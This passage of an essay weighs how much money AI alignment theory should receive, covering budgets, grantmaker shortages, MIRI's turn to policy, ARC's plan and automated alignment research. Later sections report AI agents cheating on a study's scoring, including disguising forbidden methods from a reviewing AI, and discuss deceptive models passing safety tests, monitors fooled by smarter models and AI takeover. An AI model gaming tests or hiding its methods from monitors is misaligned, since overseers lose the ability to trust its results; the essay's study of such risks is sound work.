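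This protects the funder well when there is a good measure of progress. One reader worried that $100 million was a large share of all the money available for reducing AI risk, so doing well on the measure should mean solving a large share of the problem. Hobbhahn accepts that researchers may improve their results on the measure without improving safety, and thinks funders should probably stop a programme if that keeps happening.

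Theory is harder to fit into this scheme. An automated system could prove thousands of theorems that have nothing to do with making AI safe, so counting theorems would be a poor measure. Hobbhahn calls automated conceptual research "the holy grail" for such a grant, but he is much less sure how to automate it than how to automate the monitoring or testing of models. He found AI models much worse at conceptual reasoning than he had expected from their skill at programming. He would still fund attempts because the work is so important, though he expects many to fail early.

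Hobbhahn's range is therefore an argument for spending far more on safety, and he doesn't say how much of it should go to theory. Jones's model also supports spending far more without specifying theory's share. Jones counts anything that lowers the risk as spending, and Gilson reports that Jones's ideas include international controls like those on nuclear weapons, and a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. An agreement to slow AI development might account for most of the cost that his model justifies without funding any theorists.

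The table shows how much theory would receive if it had 1, 5 or 20 per cent of different funding totals. Theory's present share is a few per cent.

| Yearly spending on AI safety | Theory gets 1% | Theory gets 5% | Theory gets 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Hobbhahn's minimum) | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $50 billion (Hobbhahn's maximum) | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
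| $310 billion (1% of US GDP) | $3.1 billion | $15.5 billion | $62 billion |

The results range from $10 million to $62 billion, so a total for AI safety is almost no help in estimating how much theory needs until someone justifies theory's share of it. Donors are expected to award about $1.85 billion in 2026, which is already more than Hobbhahn's minimum. More money for safety may well help theorists, as it has since 2024, but funders decide separately how much of it goes to theory.

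Someone can also think that alignment is badly neglected and still want to spend little on theory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, complained that very little research addressed the core of the problem with a plan for solving it within five years. Yet he was very sceptical of ARC's heuristic arguments, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and rough intuitions rather than sophisticated theory. Even with a much larger safety budget, he might have given ARC nothing.

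To fill this gap, supporters of theory need to show that another dollar would do at least as much good there as in experiments, security or policy. Hoogland has tried to make part of this case, telling Hsu that better understanding improves safety faster than it makes AI more capable. He also expects trial and error to become less useful as AI systems grow more expensive to build, because researchers will need theory to work out where to look. These arguments concern theory's value relative to the alternatives, so unlike the size of the possible loss, they can help determine what share of funding theory should get.

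### Building a budget from the number of researchers

A simpler way to test the claim is to multiply the number of theorists the world should employ by the yearly cost of each. Earlier examples suggest three figures for that cost: $200,000 at CORAL; $300,000 for Resolution's lowest-paid research scientists, including overheads; and $600,000 for Resolution's staff, including computing, if its base grant lasts three years.

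| Researchers | At $200,000 each | At $300,000 each | At $600,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| 300 | $60 million | $90 million | $180 million |
| 500 | $100 million | $150 million | $300 million |

A hundred researchers at CORAL's cost per person would need $20 million a year. The narrow count puts the field at 45 to 100 people today, and its annual funding has passed $20 million. Theory therefore already receives the tens of millions of dollars a year that some have argued it needs.

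Three hundred researchers at $300,000 each would cost $90 million. The wide count for late 2026 is 95 to 175 people, including engineers and support staff, so reaching 300 would mean at least doubling or tripling the number of researchers. It would also allow about 27 people on each of the eleven approaches, which is fairly consistent with the argument for trying many approaches at once.

Five hundred researchers at $600,000 each would cost $300 million. By Arb Research's estimate, there would then be about as many theorists as people adjusting models' outputs. At $300,000 each, the same 500 researchers would cost $150 million, so half of the $300 million comes from the higher cost per person.

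The higher cost is plausible if theory groups have to compete with companies. A job notice that Hsu published with *AI DOOM*, the episode with Hoogland, lists salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for technical posts at Mechanize, a startup that builds environments for training and testing AI models. The top salary is for an engineer who designs tests for misaligned behaviour. If benefits and other overheads add 30 per cent, matching that pay would cost $390,000 to $650,000 per person before any spending on AI. But many mathematicians work at universities for much less, and some would rather stay there, so a field that relied more on professors could cost considerably less.

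AI use could add a similar amount. If each of 300 researchers used $1,000 of AI services a day for 230 working days a year, it would cost $69 million and raise the $90 million budget to $159 million. At $5,000 a day, AI would cost $345 million, far more than the researchers. Far fewer than 500 theorists could therefore use a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, if they had found a way to turn large amounts of AI work into reliable results.

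Of these budgets, $60 million to $180 million a year is the easiest to defend. It would pay for about 300 people, enough for a substantial team on every existing approach, and the upper end would also cover some computing. A larger budget would require more qualified researchers than now exist, or evidence that automated theory works.

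## Could the field use much more money well?

A field's absorptive capacity is how much more money it can spend before each extra dollar buys much less. A budget of $60 million to $180 million a year could pay about 300 theorists, but only if 300 suitable people exist. The field would also need experienced researchers to supervise them and grantmakers who can tell good proposals from bad ones. If it runs short of any of these, extra money mostly raises salaries or goes unspent.

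Supervision can limit growth even when money is plentiful. If 20 people can each lead a team of four junior researchers, the field can make good use of only 100 people, however many apply. If one junior in ten becomes a leader each year and nobody leaves, the total grows by 4 × 0.1, or 40 per cent a year.

| Year | Leaders | Leaders and juniors | Yearly cost at $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 100 | $30 million |
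| 1 | 28 | 140 | $42 million |
| 2 | 39 | 196 | $59 million |
| 3 | 55 | 274 | $82 million |
| 4 | 77 | 384 | $115 million |

The inputs are illustrative, though 100 people is close to the field's present size. On these assumptions, the field would take more than three years to reach 300 people, or about six years if only one junior in 20 became a leader each year. Donors could speed this up by attracting people who can already lead, such as professors from neighbouring subjects.

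### Is the limit money or grantmakers?

In July 2023 John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, argued in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had suddenly run short of money. For years they had told him they could fund everyone they found promising and still have money left. Then Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant round, received many more promising applications than it could fund. The LTFF, which was funding Wentworth's own research, could not afford all the grants it wanted to make. He relied mostly on word of mouth and did not know whether the shortage would last.

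One respondent blamed the collapse of FTX. Its Future Fund had set a low bar for grants, and its money, along with the promise of more, had drawn many people into the field. When the fund closed, they turned to the remaining donors.

Others had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that the real shortage was of people qualified to assess grants. One participant calculated that Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. A small grant can take nearly as much work to assess as a large one, so funding independent researchers takes far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar. But Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants after FTX collapsed, which suggests that money was short too.

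By May 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, no longer lacked money, but it did lack grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if he hired one fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) cites an estimate that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world.

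The writer Scott Alexander, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the fund's temporary evaluators distribute millions after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that some good groups want money from other donors, some would spend the extra money on things below Coefficient Giving's bar, and some are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. His staff also spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes longer than reading applications.

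None of Alexander's five organisations mainly does theory. A donor can quickly give more to a well-known group with a clear plan, but judging a proposal in agent foundations requires someone who understands it. Theory probably needs only a handful of such people, since the whole field has only 45 to 100 people by the narrow count. Funders can also ask people in the field to judge proposals, as Tallinn does with his speculators. The shortage of grantmakers is therefore less of an obstacle for theory than it first appears, provided funders let experts choose what to fund.

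### Public money and work that is hard to check

Some participants in the 2023 discussion wanted governments to pay for more alignment research, but Wentworth said he would prefer no funding at all. If a government spent $100 billion a year, he expected a flood of projects that were about alignment only in name. He thought the people doing them would soon make up more than 90 per cent of the field, and that reputations and future grants would then depend on their standards.

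He compared this to a folk tale in which a farmer ties a ribbon around the tree where a leprechaun's gold is buried. When the farmer comes back with a shovel, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Good research would still exist in such a field, but newcomers and donors would struggle to find it. Cancer research can survive a lot of poor work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help, but alignment has no equivalent test.

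Mathematicians can check the proofs in a theory paper, but as another participant noted, the mathematics can be valid and have nothing to do with real AI systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes a public collection of computer-checked proofs relevant to AI safety, including verdicts on solutions to its own open problems. Such a collection can save reviewers a lot of time checking correctness, but they still have to decide whether each theorem matters.

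Wentworth's critics replied that universities already support specialised research that no politician understands. They also doubted that private donors choose much better, since most grantmakers don't examine the technical details. Machine learning is a huge field that gets a lot of public money and makes rapid progress, though its researchers can test ideas quickly and its leading conferences reject about three quarters of papers.

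One critic credited France's success in pure mathematics partly to its many secure, publicly funded posts, and counted 13 of 66 Fields Medals for France against 15 for the United States, which has about five times the population. The comparison is a good argument for secure posts, but a medal committee can recognise excellent pure mathematics far more easily than a donor can recognise useful alignment theory.

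Wentworth's argument depends more on the amount of money and who chooses the projects than on whether the money comes from taxes. He assumed that politicians would choose, or defer to whichever experts the field happened to respect. UK AISI's Alignment Project used specialists, and its £27 million is a tiny fraction of $100 billion. His warning applies better to a private donor who tries to spend several hundred million dollars on theory in a year or two.

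### Should funders lower the bar?

In another exchange on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wanted grantmakers to pay talented young people with ideas and ask no questions. The commenter argued that most such people could not yet prove their ability, and that by the time they had impressive CVs it might be too late to influence AI.

A researcher who had benefited from early-career support disagreed. He compared the funder's choice to a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide how often to try each of several slot machines with unknown payouts. He argued that funders had already made many grants for study and career changes, and that none had led to research that changed the field. He thought they should set a somewhat higher bar and try other things.

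A third participant proposed different criteria for funding. Funders would support people for at least two years, require little output, and continue supporting those whose thinking was developing well. Experienced alignment researchers would judge their progress after at least a year of occasional conversations. A good criticism of existing ideas would count as much as a new proposal, because in a field with few leads it helps to know which directions to avoid. Each established researcher might receive five "tokens", each funding one person.

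This would be cheap to try. If 20 researchers each used five tokens, and every recipient got the $6,000 a month that Iliad pays its fellows, two years would cost $14.4 million. The greater demand would be on the established researchers' time. The record of earlier grants is weak evidence against the programme, since many of them were short and paid for training. The sceptic agreed that it would be a great programme to run, but worried that newcomers would waste time if they looked for original ideas before they understood why alignment was hard.

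### What employers want

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found many promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore chose people who needed little help. They relied heavily on references from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would take up time their senior staff did not have. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar difficulty finding people who can lead work independently.

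Demand may be moving towards the skills that theory needs. In a 2024 report for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues distinguished "iterators", who develop existing lines of research, from "connectors", who start new ones, and "amplifiers", who manage and communicate. None of the four types of organisation they listed gave connectors first priority. In late 2025, most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments.

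These are the impressions of employers, most of whom do experiments, policy or communications. They are reasonable evidence that supervision is scarce across AI safety, but they don't show how many theorists anyone would hire. What employers expect over the next two years may also not turn into jobs. Someone who trains to start a new line of theory may still find that most vacancies are for running experiments.

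### What training programmes produce

Zurek estimates that AI safety fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10 per cent founded organisations. MATS is prestigious and can choose from many strong applicants, some of whom would have entered the field anyway, so its success does not show what an average programme adds.

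The 80 per cent also covers every kind of AI safety work, so a theorist who switches to policy counts as a success for MATS despite adding nothing to theory. PIBBSS and Iliad are closer to theory, but there is less evidence of their results. PIBBSS has individual examples, such as Shai's career at Simplex. Iliad's fellowship is too recent for its alumni's careers to show much.

Theory mentors also look for more than mathematical ability. When MATS advertised a project with Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, it warned that an excellent mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems were useful. Employers told MATS that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Telling them apart probably takes even longer in theoretical work, where it can take months to learn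 that an idea fails.

### How to read an application count

The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications, and many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. These figures show demand for funding, but because anyone can apply with little effort, they do not show how many of the rejected proposals would have produced good research.

Acceptance rates can also make competition look fiercer than it is. If the same 1,000 people apply to five programmes with 30 places each, every programme accepts 3 per cent of its applicants, but together the programmes have places for 150 people, or 15 per cent.

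Zurek found that many research fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, despite their low acceptance rates. The organisers may be right that the remaining applicants are not good enough, or they may be rejecting good ones by mistake, since each application gets little attention and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Funding more places would not help in either case, but better selection would help if good applicants are being rejected.

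A funder could learn more by publishing how many proposals it judged good enough but could not afford. It could then follow some of the applicants it turned down for this reason for a few years and compare their work with its grantees' work. If the two groups did equally well, the funder would have good reason to expand.

### Will mathematicians and physicists move?

Experienced academics could relieve the shortage of leaders faster than new graduates can, and some have started to move into the field. Mike Winer gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 to join the Alignment Research Center. The center had only eight employees when Antena 3 described his work in *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* ("A physics genius is working on the formula that could stop the apocalypse"). The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a six-week programme on the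 mathematics of AI safety in late 2025 because it believed that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but did not know how to start.

Mathematicians who worry about AI may also go to the companies that build it. In July 2026, before he founded his institute, Tsimerman thought an AI company was the best place to work on safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* expresses alarm that leading mathematicians were joining OpenAI without having thought about the danger at all. It expects that persuading such people not to go would be much easier than turning them into alignment researchers.

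Many others see no reason to change. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress that July. Many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least for the near future, and expected it to complement their skills. AI's results since then may have changed some minds, but the interviews are evidence against the idea that the whole profession is ready to leave.

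Mathematicians who want to help need suitable problems. Readers of the essay on mathematicians' distress disagreed about whether alignment has any. One thought that many problems in agent foundations were either too vague or too hard. Another had given up directing people to the parts that matter, because few were willing to work on an unclear question for years. A mathematician behind *Math for AI safety* was more hopeful, and had published a collection of open problems in eight areas. Claude and GPT had generated the original material, which ran to more than 100 pages.

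AI can produce plenty of problems, but experienced people have to work out which are worth solving. Winer found that even strong mathematicians need a lot explained to them. When he presented his work to visitors from Berkeley, he filled a whiteboard with equations and asked whether they made sense. Nobody answered, so he started again with the reason for doing the research. A professor who joins the field may quickly become a leader, but will first need some of an existing leader's time.

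### What sudden growth does to a small field

When experienced people are scarce, a large new budget can raise their pay without adding researchers. Suppose several groups compete for the same ten theorists and their salaries rise from $300,000 to $450,000. Donors then spend $1.5 million more a year for the same ten people. Higher pay adds researchers only if it attracts people from outside theory or keeps some from leaving. Resolution's salaries may well do both, but they also make it harder for small groups to keep staff. If a group has only two researchers and one leaves, it may have to close.

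Training costs are rising too. MATS gave fellows a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks in summer 2026. For a winter programme of similar length starting in January 2027, MATS (2026) offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, for technical fellows, up to $16,000 a month for computing. The maximum per fellow has risen from $27,000 to about $60,000, excluding housing, meals and travel. The extra money may be well spent on experiments, but it does little for a theorist who needs a mentor more than computing.

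Short grants can also push people towards whatever gives quick results. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a later essay by Wentworth, describes two imaginary newcomers with a few months of funding. Alice tries to get a model to reveal what it knows, the problem ARC illustrated with the security camera. She learns why it is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy. Bob studies debate and produces some small results, so he continues and donors keep paying him. If this happens often enough, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not debate is the important subject.

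Wentworth thinks this has already happened to most of the field, though he largely assumes it and offers no measurements. Many researchers would reply that an easier problem can be a step towards a harder one. But his mechanism is plausible even if he is wrong about debate, and more short grants would strengthen it. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says can often see how to begin on the hard problems, and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

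The field may have trouble noticing when its standards slip. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the AI safety community. Many avoid journals because they think there is too little time. Outside reviewers might not know which theorems matter for alignment, but they could catch errors and point out when another discipline has already solved a problem.

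#### When the NIH budget doubled

In American medical research, grants became harder to win after a period of rapid funding growth ended. Congress doubled the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then let it level off. Universities had meanwhile built laboratories and hired scientists who depended on grants. By the agency's figures, about 30 per cent of applications for research projects succeeded in 2003, but about 20 per cent did in 2006.

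Competition increased partly because there were many more applications, and partly because a grant that lasts several years commits money from future budgets. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on four-year grants, and a quarter of them end each year, freeing $25 million for new ones. If its budget rises to $115 million, it can spend $40 million on new grants that year. If the budget then stays at $115 million, $90 million of the next year's budget is already committed, so the money for new grants falls by more than a third, to $25 million.

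The doubling of the NIH budget suggests that funders should increase spending gradually and keep some money for the years after the growth ends. It isn't an argument against giving a science more money, because it paid for a great deal of research. Theory funding has grown much faster than the NIH budget did, but it started from a tiny base and the field can draw on many trained mathematicians, so the same rate of growth is less disruptive than it would be in medicine.

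### Prizes, fellowships, professors or institutes?

The best way to spend more money depends on which shortage a donor wants to relieve. Here is roughly what $10 million would buy in each case.

| Way of spending | Assumed cost | What $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $100,000 each | 100 prizes |
| Two-year fellowships | $6,000 a month, stipend only | 69 fellows |
| Permanent professorships | $5 million each | 2 posts |
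| A large institute | $600,000–900,000 per person per year, as at Resolution | 11–17 people for a year |

The $5 million cost of a professorship assumes that a university invests the money and spends 4 per cent of it, or $200,000, each year. The prize figure is only an example.

A prize lets a donor pay for a result without guessing who will achieve it. Prizes work well for precise conjectures, particularly if a computer can check the proof, but badly when nobody yet knows the right definition, and they provide no income to researchers who are looking for one. As AI gets better at proving theorems, prizes may also mostly reward people for running AI on well-stated problems, when the field more urgently needs people who can state new ones.

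Fellowships can support the search for research ideas, and a two-year fellowship would give a newcomer time to drop a bad idea and try another. A doctorate gives even longer, and one Manifund regrantor offered to consider funding exploratory doctorates. Critics thought that pressure to publish would push students towards less risky topics. One critic looked at about a dozen professors on a list of possible supervisors and guessed that only one or two would really let a student explore.

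Permanent posts would protect theorists from such pressure and let them supervise students for decades. Coefficient Giving could have endowed 32 such posts with the $160 million it gave Resolution. But universities often take a year or more to fill a post, and a professor may later change subject. If Irving is right that superintelligence is two or three years away, most of the benefit would come too late.

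A large institute can start much sooner, but it is the option most likely to take leaders from existing groups. A donor who wants the field to grow should therefore ask an institute how many people it will employ and how many new leaders it will train or attract from elsewhere. Two-year fellowships deserve a larger share of funding than they get now, because they cost little and some fellows could be leading teams by the time a bigger budget arrives.

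## Is theory a better use of money than experiments?

Donors could spend most of the money meant for theory on experiments with trained models instead, and experiments have the better record so far. Resolution's founders acknowledged in their launch announcement that no theory nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. This supports their case for a bigger organisation but also counts against Timaeus, where four of the seven founders had worked.

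Experimenters also find out sooner whether they are right. They can often measure within days whether a new training method makes a model misbehave less. A theorist may work on a definition for years before anyone can tell whether it describes real AI systems. If Irving is right that superintelligence is two or three years away, much of today's theory will not be ready by then.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they don't, he thinks they could work in principle, but people may well lose control of AI anyway because developers apply them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, his own organisation. Better training, testing and monitoring would help in that situation, and ARC's mathematics would matter much less.

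### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then moved in 2017 to alignment research with much more engineering. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

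MIRI had concluded that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might require few further advances. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine years away.

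MIRI had long put more hope in research than in an international agreement to halt AI development, because such an agreement seemed so hard to achieve. But politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described growing pessimism about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hope that governments would agree to stop.

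The agent foundations team lost their jobs because of the change. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had lost much of his research time that year to the discussions behind the decision, and then to applying for grants and jobs. At the end of 2025, MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research.

This history is weaker evidence against theory than it looks. The programme Soares called a failure was the engineering-heavy one, not agent foundations. MIRI also thought most of the alignment field was avoiding the central difficulties, and by then most of the field was doing experiments. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and said people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. MIRI's change is therefore an argument for policy over all alignment research, and gives donors little reason to prefer experiments to theory.

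Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the decision. Lisa Thiergart thought research was what MIRI could do best in the medium and long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce frameworks for safety standards. One reader of the announcement objected that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, their failure is weak evidence of what a larger and more varied group could do.

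Policy work could also make theory more valuable. The halt that MIRI wants would last until people understood AI far better, and somebody would have to do the research needed to reach that understanding.

### What experiments can miss

Developers can train a model by penalising bad behaviour in test situations. The model may learn to behave well, or it may learn only to avoid penalties, and developers can't always tell from the tests which it has learned. Christiano worries that a very capable model that only avoids penalties could eventually take control from people, so that nobody could penalise it. Experiments on today's models may not show how a more capable model would behave.

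Many experimental projects could also fail for the same reason. If every way of adjusting the training process eventually produces models that only avoid penalties, all the research on those adjustments will fail at once. Monitoring could fail too, once people can no longer recognise a harmful action even when another AI points it out. Christiano expects that people would then have months or years, rather than decades, to find a new approach while also dealing with many emergencies, so he wants researchers to do some of that thinking now.

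AI companies have little commercial reason to pay for this preparation. An experiment can improve the model they are about to sell, while a published theorem may take years to become useful and will help their competitors just as much. Theory has also been cheaper than experiments.

Defenders of mathematical safety research add that theorists identified several problems years before experimenters could study them. They think that nobody knows how soon powerful AI will arrive, and that methods good enough for human-level AI may not work for superintelligence. Mathematicians who move into alignment are often unsuited to experimental work, so funding them takes few people away from experiments. Defenders also consider mathematical research less likely than most safety work to help developers build more capable AI.

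Critics of this defence asked for examples of theory that had helped experimenters. Its supporters cited research on the inner workings of models, which is partly a response to the fear of hidden deception. They also cited goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. They related goal misgeneralisation to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A critic replied that both ideas came from conceptual argument and had needed no mathematics.

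The reply is fair, though agent foundations has always included conceptual work. Theorists have been better at identifying problems than at solving them, so the examples support funding a few careful thinkers more than they support funding large programmes to prove theorems. Another reader doubted that the work was always harmless, because some ideas about planning and search could also help people build more capable AI. This reader had kept several such ideas private for more than a year.

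### What funded theory has shown

Donors can also judge theory by whether its predictions about real networks come true. Simplex precisely predicted a fractal inside a transformer and then found it. This was a clear success for the theory, but the test used only one very simple source of data and did not make any model safer.

Timaeus has worked with much larger models, using singular learning theory to choose when and how to intervene in training. Resolution describes this as one of the few alignment agendas to connect pure theory with practical applications in models with billions of parameters. But Resolution has an interest in praising these applications, and its launch announcement gives no measurements of how well they work. A convincing test would be to use the theory to choose a small change to a large model's training data, predict how much the change will reduce a behaviour such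 as deception, and get better results than trial and error.

ARC's main prediction is that studying a network's weights can reveal rare behaviour more efficiently than testing the network on random inputs. Developers can also search for dangerous inputs, use another AI to label catastrophic outputs, and train the model on what they find. ARC's *Competing with sampling* warns that a model smarter than the labelling AI could learn to fool it.

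In earlier work, current and former ARC researchers tried to use a model's internals to estimate the chance of rare outputs. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, these methods beat naive sampling but not every alternative. The team then turned to simpler networks with random weights, where it could develop a theory of when such methods should beat the alternatives.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now thinks its plan needs four components, plus an optional fifth.

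| Component | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| A way to estimate behaviour from weights | Outperforms sampling on simple networks with random weights |
| A way to find and use the structure that training adds | ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Little work so far, but the problem now looks like a series of definite technical questions |
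| A definition of the behaviour to train for | Very little recent work |
| Optional: a way to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons | On hold, because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture |

ARC has therefore confirmed its prediction only for untrained networks, the easiest case. Untrained networks do nothing useful or dangerous, so the results that matter for safety will have to be about trained ones. ARC has made some progress on trained two-layer networks, and has opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks.

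Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by around 2 per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. That would be a remarkable return for an organisation that probably spends less than $7 million a year, but the estimate is a director's guess about his own project. He also thinks that if his plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will discover this within 6 to 12 months.

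Experimental research also has weaknesses. In the discussion of his announcement, Christiano said that developers could make an AI takeover significantly less likely by pushing existing methods much harder. A commenter replied that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. The commenter had the impression that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at similar rates in every company's models, although some companies had invested much more in alignment than others. If Christiano is right, more money for experiments could still reduce the risk considerably.

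Even Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment research should aim to build scientific understanding of AI, with only "a bit of effort" going to fundamentally new methods such as ARC's. Research on scientific understanding can include theory of trained networks, like that of Timaeus and Simplex, so he is not arguing for experiments alone. But given the record, donors have little reason to move most of their experimental funding to theory.

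### When AI does the experiments

AI can now do some experimental alignment research by itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. They worked for up to 48 hours and could train the model with each method for about 30 minutes on one chip. A method scored well only if it improved the model on several tests at once without noticeably harming its general abilities. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

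The best methods reduced all ten failures on tests the agents had not seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The conditions favoured the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts.

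An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips and the people who built the tests. CORAL spends about four times that on a researcher each week, so theory may no longer be cheaper than experiments.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, took about 60 hours to find about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65 per cent. The released model scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. Researchers who use theory to choose training data now have to do better than this kind of rapid trial and error.

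The study covers only failures that people already know how to measure. It leaves out scalable oversight and eliciting what a model knows, two problems that ARC and Resolution study, because researchers would struggle to check the answers. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect progress to slow when a failure appears only after a model has worked for days, because each attempt will take much longer.

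The agents mostly refined familiar ideas. They used the same basic approach in 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy and 95 per cent of those for power seeking. In two extra runs, agents had to propose more novel methods. The resulting method did much better in open-ended audits of power seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, though a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden method from the AI that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts was among the results the researchers reported. Cheating will be harder to catch without a reliable test of whether a method works.

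### Research that nobody can easily check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could mislead people about safety without intending to. Irving and Pfau co-wrote it shortly before they helped found Resolution. The paper calls a task "crisp" if it has a clear standard of success and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding what the theorem implies about a real AI system is fuzzy.

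People train agents partly by rewarding work that looks good to them, so when human judgement is unreliable, the mistakes that remain are likely to be the ones reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, or produce more research than anyone has time to read.

Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "ether" and gave up the idea after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Alignment researchers may not get such a chance to correct a mistake, because deploying a very powerful AI that they wrongly believe is safe could be catastrophic.

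A large body of good research can still lead to the wrong conclusion if its errors have a common cause. Suppose people start with a 20 per cent suspicion that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and the model then passes ten experiments that test for this. An honest model always passes, while a deceptive one passes each experiment half the time. If the experiments are independent, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to about 1 in 4,100.

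Now suppose the ten experiments all rest on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a deceptive model passes all ten. The remaining risk is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times as high, even if every experiment was carried out correctly. These numbers are only an example. Hundreds more experiments based on the same assumption would hardly reduce the risk further.

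Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, and theory could contribute to both. Researchers could learn to predict how training a model on tasks people can check will affect its work on tasks they can't. The paper suggests learning theory as one way to do this. Alternatively, they could use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into easier parts, but debate and similar methods do not yet deal properly with evidence whose errors have a common cause. Cheap automated experiments could therefore make some kinds of theory more valuable.

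Agents also need to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The paper estimated that other researchers would agree with them on 77 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

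In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their choices in pairs and revised them, while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their choices. Another reader calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

The researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they talked. All the proposals were for experiments, so the test provides little evidence about how well models would judge theory. But the low agreement weakens the argument that donors should prefer experiments because they are easier to evaluate. Experts can disagree about whether an experiment was worth running, even though its results may be easy to check.

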